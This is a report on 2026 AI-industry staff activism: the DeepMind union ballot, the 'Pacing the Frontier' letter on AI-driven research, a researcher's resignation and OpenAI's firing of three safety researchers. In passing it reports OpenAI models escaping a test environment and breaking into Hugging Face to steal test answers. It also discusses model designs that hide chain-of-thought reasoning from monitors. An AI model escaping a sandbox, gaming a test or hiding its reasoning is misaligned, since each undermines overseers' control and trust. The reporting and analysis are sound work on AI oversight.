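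The proposed bargaining unit, the employees for whom the unions would negotiate, had about 1,000 people. The CWU does not appear to have published the turnout or its membership at DeepMind, so it is unclear what share of the unit voted yes. The result would round to 98 percent if 39 of 40 voters had said yes, which is about 4 percent of the unit, or if 490 of 500 had, which is almost half. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind workers had joined in recent months, but he gave no figure.

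The union members' near-unanimous vote is also unsurprising, because people who join a union usually want their employer to deal with it. The vote mainly confirmed that the members were ready to go ahead.

Their supporters wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge it had dropped in 2025. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. But the unions formally asked to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, which adds that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to fall outside bargaining. Recognition would therefore give the unions regular meetings with management but no guaranteed say over a Pentagon contract.

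One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had never had very direct leverage. The researcher said they had succeeded in the past by making controversial projects too troublesome to continue, and hoped a union could help them do so again.

### Recognition and strikes since May

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 20 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The same unions had already applied to the committee once over Google UK, and it published its decisions in November 2025, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain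 in May 2026.

Google told DeepMind staff by email that the talks could lead to a vote of all eligible employees within months, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report based on The Guardian. The company promised to treat employees the same whether or not they joined a union.

That vote had still not happened on 1 December 2026, when Steinhorn (2026) described it as coming soon in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. By then the unit had grown to about 1,200 people. Employees told Steinhorn that management had first claimed unions were undemocratic and now argued that staff could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts they worked on.

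In November Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, meet employees in its UK offices and encourage them to join (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it had signed to comply with new employment law. The agreement doesn't oblige Google to negotiate with the union.

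The threatened "research strikes" don't seem to have taken place either. In a research strike, employees would keep coming to work but avoid work likely to substantially improve core products such as Gemini. Reports in May differed on how firm the plan was. The CWU told Nolan that research strikes were part of the wider campaign, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that staff were "considering" them. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind employee said only that "we would discuss" one if Google ignored their concerns. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in the union drive before resigning over military contracts, said in December that she was not claiming a strike was close.

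Like other strikes, a research strike would need many people to have much effect, and the strikers could call it off. But research results are unpredictable, so management might find it hard to distinguish a strike from an ordinary slow month. To put much pressure on Google, the strikers would have to disclose their numbers, which would expose them to the risk of retaliation that had kept many people from signing letters by name. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind has difficulty replacing researchers, which gives the strikers some protection.

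### What a ballot can measure

The planned ballot would be the first vote in this campaign to count supporters and opponents across the whole London office, not just among union members. The letter's organisers could report how many people signed, but not whether the others disagreed, were afraid or never saw the letter. In a recognition ballot, the number of eligible voters is fixed beforehand, and opponents can vote no.

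| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | CWU vote at DeepMind | Planned DeepMind ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Current Google and OpenAI staff | CWU members at DeepMind | About 1,200 London staff |
| Question | Should the companies refuse two military uses? | Should the unions seek recognition? | Should the unions bargain for staff? |
| Opposition | Not counted | 2 percent or so | Counted |
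| Known result | Nearly 900 signatures by 10 March | 98 percent in favour, turnout unpublished | No vote by 1 December 2026 |

A recent vote at another company shows how different the two methods can look. In November 2026 the UK staff of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted on whether to recognise a union. Turnout was 93.2 percent, and 75.3 percent of voters were against, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The union said hundreds of people had voted for it. They were about 23 percent of eligible staff, while about 70 percent voted against and about 7 percent didn't vote.

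If the union's supporters at Rockstar had published a letter instead, readers would have seen hundreds of names but not the much larger group that disagreed. At DeepMind's London office, 23 percent would be about 276 people, slightly more than signed Turner's petition. The Rockstar result shows that a large number of sincere supporters can still be a clear minority, but it can't predict how DeepMind will vote because the companies and grievances are different.

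Secrecy helps for a similar reason. The people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" anonymously still had to trust the organisers, who checked where they worked. In a secret ballot, an employee can support the union without managers knowing, or oppose it without disappointing her friends. Nobody sees a running total, which removes one cause of the cascades described earlier. Voters' judgments still won't be independent, because they will have spent months talking to one another, but they will have heard arguments from both management and the union.

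Low turnout would weaken these advantages. According to Steinhorn, the unions need more yes votes than no votes, and the organisers hope more than half of the office will take part. If 601 of the 1,200 employees voted, 301 yes votes, about a quarter of the staff, could win. The views of the 599 who didn't vote would be almost as hard to judge as those of people who don't sign a letter.

Even a high turnout in the union ballot would not show what DeepMind's staff think of the Pentagon contract. An engineer might vote for the union because she wants better pay and have no objection to the contract. Another might oppose the contract but distrust unions. The letters were directly about military AI but recorded only the views of employees who chose to sign, while the planned ballot will be open to the whole office but is about bargaining. Measuring staff opinion of the contract would require a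 separate secret vote of all DeepMind employees on that question.

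## The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint request to the US government. Staff had opposed their own management in the campaigns over military contracts, but this time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed alongside his employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

The signers were worried about AI systems that do AI research. If models take over the work of designing and training their successors, each generation could build the next one faster than people can follow, a process called recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts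 AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the break-in seems to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

### What the signers asked for

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full letter, which has fewer than 200 words. The signers warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools, some technical and some for governance, that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI.

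The signers were asking for the option to slow down in the future. They did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026 or say when one should. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misreported the letter in its headline and opening sentence, which said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* was more accurate and described the letter as "not a call to stop".

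### Who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

Most signatures came by the end of the first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave the first total, and akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has a copy of the list saved that evening. Later totals come from thezvi, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), Notebookcheck, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

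| Date | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | SiliconANGLE, akrolsmir |
| 29 July | 1,224 | thezvi |
| 30 July | 1,273 | Le360 |
| 30 July | 1,293 | Notebookcheck |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison |

The shares below are akrolsmir's count for each company divided by its staff total, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same day and thezvi reprinted.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
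|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not known |
| Others | 18 | not given | not known |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn totals depend on what people put in their profiles. Google's share is too high because some of its signers worked outside DeepMind. Measured against Google's whole workforce of about 187,000, the share is 0.1 percent. The number of OpenAI signers kept growing after July. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn, gives the number as 394, or 3.8 percent of the LinkedIn total.

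About 24 percent of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, compared with about half of those who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. The public list still gave an employer for each anonymous signer. Le360 called the signers it counted "verified signatories" but did not explain how the organisers had verified them. The organisers seem to have known who some of the unnamed signers were, since an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name and they had chosen to display the pseudonym. The list was slightly broader than its description as "employees of frontier AI companies", since it included a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

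The senior signers were unusually prominent. Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for his own company, added his name within days. Among the big American developers, Thezvi noticed only Elon Musk's xAI as conspicuously absent.

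### Why people who disagreed could all sign

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had criticised the 2024 "right to warn" letter, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had defended it. All three signed "Pacing the Frontier". So did Sofia Liguori, who took part in DeepMind's union drive.

Thezvi credits the letter's wording. The signers called for preparation and left open whether anyone should intervene yet. They wrote of "pacing", which sounds milder than a pause or a shutdown, and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. Korbak and colleagues say their co-author Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing".

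Seventy of the first 1,134 signers added public comments, which akrolsmir also copied, and their views differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague David Clyde feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and said the world might never need it.

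Signing made sense for all of them because preparing for a slowdown has a much smaller downside than slowing down. Suppose developing the tools has a downside of 1 unit, and having them ready would prevent 50 units of harm if a slowdown became necessary. Anyone who thinks the chance of needing them is above 2 percent should want them built. Suppose also that slowing down immediately has a downside of 20 units and would prevent 50 units of harm if the danger has already arrived. Only people who think the chance of that is above 40 percent should want to slow down now. Hadfield and Gao could disagree about whether the chance is above 40 percent and still both sign.

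The example leaves out the possibility that someone misuses the tools. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned in his comment that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. He thought this was a reason to design better proposals early, but it could also be a reason not to build the tools.

Because the letter is worded so broadly, the signatures give a government very little guidance about when to act. If officials had the tools and asked the 1,324 signers whether to use them, the signers might be nearly unanimous or badly split, and the letter doesn't show which. The comments don't resolve this either, because the 70 people who chose to write them are not a fair sample. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people still needed to make much clearer what the ability to pace the frontier would mean.

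### Employee action with the employer's approval

The signers at Anthropic were supporting their company's existing position. In early June the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Amodei had also asked for mandatory government testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's management had helped word the letter and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The two companies employed 863 of the first 1,134 signers, or 76 percent.

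An employee risks very little by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed, and she may even feel that he expects her to sign. Any such pressure seems to have been weak, since about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the end of the first day. In November 2023, by contrast, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a different letter within a day.

Meta's signers were arguably the most at odds with their employer. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". But only 62 of the first signers worked at Meta. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google, criticised his company directly, writing that he worried it was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

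For most of the people involved, then, the letter was closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to collective action against an employer's judgment. It is also weak evidence of whether colleagues can restrain one another from acting alone, because no single signer could have launched an international programme, and a mistaken request to a government does little harm.

The employees' names could still strengthen the case their leaders were making. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians suspected the companies' claims about AI were marketing. Many engineers own shares in their companies, so they are not disinterested. But a warning signed by name by several hundred of them is better evidence than a press release, and Gao's and Clyde's comments do not sound like marketing.

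### Why a company might not slow down alone

Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If one slows down while the other races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each lab gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, even though both would do better if they slowed down together.

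In this situation, learning that a rival's employees want to slow down doesn't help, because a lab that expects its rival to slow gains by racing ahead. A penalty larger than 1 for racing would change both labs' choices, but only if someone could detect the racing. The need for detection is the argument for asking a government to build tools. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle in her comment. It can make it risky for competitors to agree on anything, including safety.

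The labs' incentives may not be quite so bad. A lab may fear disaster enough that its payoff from racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is only 2. It will then slow down if it trusts the rival to do the same, so information matters, as it did for Google and OpenAI in February. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for it themselves before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped coordination would become possible once people in China and the United States could see that those in the other country also wanted to slow down.

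Amodei's signature carries more of this information than an engineer's, because he can actually slow a company down. It still commits him to nothing.

### Objections

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had partly addressed this by calling for an international effort. Another reply is that Chinese labs progress quickly partly because they follow American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Slowing American labs would therefore also slow Chinese labs to some extent. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would erase a chunk of the US lead but probably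 not all of it.

These are rough estimates of something very hard to measure, and Chinese labs might find other ways to catch up. But if the estimates are right, they also weaken the signers' claim that no country can risk slowing down alone. ChinaTalk draws this conclusion and argues that the United States could regulate before reaching an agreement with China.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, but much less so to an engineer who can't set the company's schedule. The standard answer, that less cautious rivals would take the lead if the most cautious lab stopped, is a much weaker argument against a delay of a few weeks than against stopping completely. By late July OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, so competition evidently leaves some room to slow down.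 Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, passed on a warning that ordinary people would hear "competitive pressure" as "we don't want to stop making money".

Other critics suspected the big labs of lobbying for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive". Limits on the most advanced AI research would first affect the signers' own companies, which counts against the charge. But a wealthy company can absorb the cost of inspections more easily than a new one, so the effect on competition would depend heavily on details that the letter doesn't include.

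Four days before the letter, a group of technology companies published a statement defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 corporate signatories, and OpenAI signed later. The two positions are compatible, but they are in tension because no government can slow the spread of a model that is already on thousands of computers.

What to measure is also unclear. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI development, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred the term "pacing" to "pause". A rule that slows development once AI reaches a certain level can't work unless inspectors can tell when it has. The signers could answer that a way to measure the frontier is one of the tools they want people to build.

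In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take a reasonable middle position, recommending that the government start with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. They warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other large benefits, and they aren't certain the labs' forecasts are correct.

### What the government did

Members of Congress responded quickly. Ted Lieu connected the letter to his proposal for an AI "kill switch". A week after the letter's publication, Gottheimer (2026) endorsed its request in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules.

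The White House was the signers' main audience and a difficult one. The Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed it as a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk.

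The state lawmakers who led the writing of three AI safety laws decided not to wait for the federal government. In a statement released through the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Much like Sinofsky, they put the responsibility back on the companies.

The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill in late November. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, too early for the letter to have inspired it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Officials would need this information to pace AI development, but collecting it would not slow development. The bill would also stop states from imposing some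 duties of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the extent of this restriction remained in dispute.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, after a campaign in which AI was a major issue. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expected both parties to support some new rules, but thought divided government made the rules' scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Democratic leaders had not yet decided whether to create a special committee on AI.

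### What the companies did

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The waiting period is much more specific than anything in the July letter. It would apply to every powerful new model, so no one would have to decide when AI had become dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. It would also have more effect as AI research sped up. If developers need four months to build each generation, an added wait of two or three months slows them by about 33 to 43 percent. If automation cuts those four months to one, the same wait slows them by 67 to 75 percent. These figures assume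 that developers can't get far on the next generation without the new model's help.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and ban AI that people can't control. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) said Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

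OpenAI partly addressed the measurement problem. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November the company published figures showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time and asked other labs to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling score indicates progress. If every lab reported it comparably, outsiders could see how fast frontier models were improving. But labs would have to report their scores honestly, and a model's skill at predicting text may not show how much it speeds up research.

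In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace. By December both companies had given some evaluators access, but thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither was providing all the access it had promised, partly because the labs wanted to protect their intellectual property.

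## One resignation, three dismissals and the staff organising of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a series of posts on X. He spoke only for himself, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Six weeks earlier, more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" alongside their chief executive.

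Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but thought no rival would be as careful, so they felt they had to develop the technology first.

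He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as adding that senior people who sounded measured in the press would "express fear privately". He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different terms. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives this appeal in Turkish translation.

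Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular danger. He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, says he found Anthropic's safety work sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, an argument his colleagues could judge about as well as he could.

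He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Axios did not say how much the equity he gave up was worth, but Anthropic was reportedly planning to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

This sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it doesn't show that he was right. When many people share a worry, the one who will give up a fortune to voice it is probably among the most alarmed. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to be careful about trusting that person's judgment.

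### Colleagues who agreed afterwards

Within a day, two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

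Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at the labs fear extinction, and Marks also supported Coxon's account of the race. In the passages Nolan quotes, neither calls Anthropic irresponsible. Hubinger's ten-year timeframe runs until 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the current decade.

Other colleagues had agreed with Coxon in private. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his comments were "what we've all been saying" and that "it's just public-facing now". Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called this a good thing.

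These messages suggest that Coxon's posts revealed a view some of his colleagues already held. Members of the chat knew what the others thought, but the public and colleagues outside such chats did not. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had gathered experts' signatures partly to "create common knowledge" of their concern. Coxon achieved something similar without collecting signatures.

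More employees soon spoke under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, called the change "a bit of a dam break" and said people had kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist.

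Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The timing suggests the resignation may have added pressure, but researchers at several labs had been discussing what to do since the Hugging Face break-in in July, so he might well have written it anyway.

Hubinger and Marks's later agreement is good evidence for Coxon's claim about his colleagues' fears, because they could speak from their own experience, but it can't show how common those fears were. A 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, found that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. That is a substantial risk, but it doesn't show that everyone building AI expected catastrophe.

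The agreement is much weaker evidence that Coxon was right to post. Consulting colleagues reduces mistakes when their refusal could stop the act, but a huge number of people had read the posts by the time anyone replied. The posts went on to receive more than 115 million views. The agreement also leaves out any colleagues who thought the posts reckless but stayed silent.

Even a harmful step will usually find some sincere supporters. In the model from earlier sections, if at least one of twenty people wrongly judges a step worth −1 to be good, there is an 88 percent chance that someone else in the group does too. For a step worth −2, that chance is only 20 percent. A few colleagues' approval after the fact can therefore help rule out a gross misjudgment but not a moderate one.

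Coxon's colleagues could also have spoken out before he did, and most did not. If Leahy is right that they kept quiet because they feared embarrassment, their silence is weak evidence about whether Coxon should have posted.

The posts were also less dangerous than a leak of ambiguous test results, since they disclosed no technical secrets and readers could reject Coxon's argument. He told the New York Times that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" and that eventually "it kind of snapped". He doesn't seem to have estimated how many colleagues had considered the same step, but in his case the curse was only a modest reason to hold back.

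### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

After Coxon resigned, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed how to organise in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people told the New York Times that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies, but "rebellion" is a strong word for the conversations and requests to management that the New York Times reported.

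On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as a small, informal "skunk works project" outside normal channels. The organisers wanted to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that AI workers might be wondering whether to leave, as Coxon had, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

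Mishkin's announcement doesn't establish that she founded the group, and the New York Times did not name its founders. In November Scott Alexander, who argues for unions at AI companies on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the coalition was "already helping support interested employees" and looking into ways to do more. He didn't describe the help or say how many people had received it, but his report is the best evidence that the coalition had started work by then, though holding a company to a commitment was still an aim.

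Neither account describes the coalition's membership or how it makes decisions. This matters because the coalition could either reduce the unilateralist's curse or make it worse. If it helps anyone who has already decided to speak out, without asking what colleagues think, it would protect people who are right but also make it less risky for people who are mistaken to act alone. If members instead had to put a proposal to colleagues and accept their answer, the coalition would be using something like a threshold rule.

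Even then, near-unanimity among its members would be weak evidence of other employees' views, as the union members' vote was at DeepMind. The organisers could partly correct for this by seeking out colleagues who disagree, but people with doubts may have little reason to attend.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

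All three cared about keeping AI systems monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI had recently changed its models so that they could think for longer before producing each piece of the chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less of their reasoning in writing.

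Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Balesni had tried during the summer to persuade AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal, which Balesni posted in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist and about two dozen staff. By August Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, sent him a version without company secrets.

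On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made its thinking harder to see. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

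Each researcher has reported what the company said at the time. The last column gives an OpenAI spokeswoman's later comments to the Wall Street Journal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
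| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

In public, OpenAI said more generally that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct, without specifying the violations. In a statement on 9 October, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had just published. The research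 leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that they generally kept employment matters private.

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of The Information's story and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the story undermined their own efforts to agree limits with other companies. Greenblatt has also denied being the source of any leak to The Information. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never put that accusation to them.

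Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious breach or because they had become inconvenient. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. The researchers' denials are weak evidence too, because someone who had leaked would probably also deny it. Astral Codex Ten says the leak accusations "now seem to be false" but doesn't explain what rules them out.

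Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitorability. Balesni has been less certain about the reason. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wished it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but so had hundreds of her colleagues, with the company's approval, so her signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

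OpenAI had a real interest in protecting its designs. When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, it too withheld model architectures because of the high risk of a leak. But companies can't agree to avoid a dangerous design unless their staff discuss it with outsiders. An encrypted conversation about that design may look suspicious to a security team looking for a leak, even if no one shared a secret.

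If the researchers are right that The Information's story set back their work, the episode is also an example of the spoiler case. Balesni had been consulting colleagues, executives and a board member, which is roughly what the principle of conformity recommends. Somebody else could damage that effort by speaking to a reporter without consulting any of them. The source may have had good reasons, since the public has an interest in knowing that a powerful model is hard to monitor, but they made that decision for everyone involved.

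### Whether the dismissals made colleagues afraid

The three researchers' letter, published on 8 October, was mostly about the people who still worked at OpenAI. They addressed it to the company's safety oversight bodies and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with those groups.

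In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were saying they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

Korbak is well placed to hear from former colleagues, but his account is secondhand, and he has a personal stake in the dispute. Some public behaviour fits his account. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that current OpenAI employees had not commented at all, while former employees criticised the company openly. Fear would explain current employees' silence, but so would ignorance of the facts or an ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' dismissals in public.

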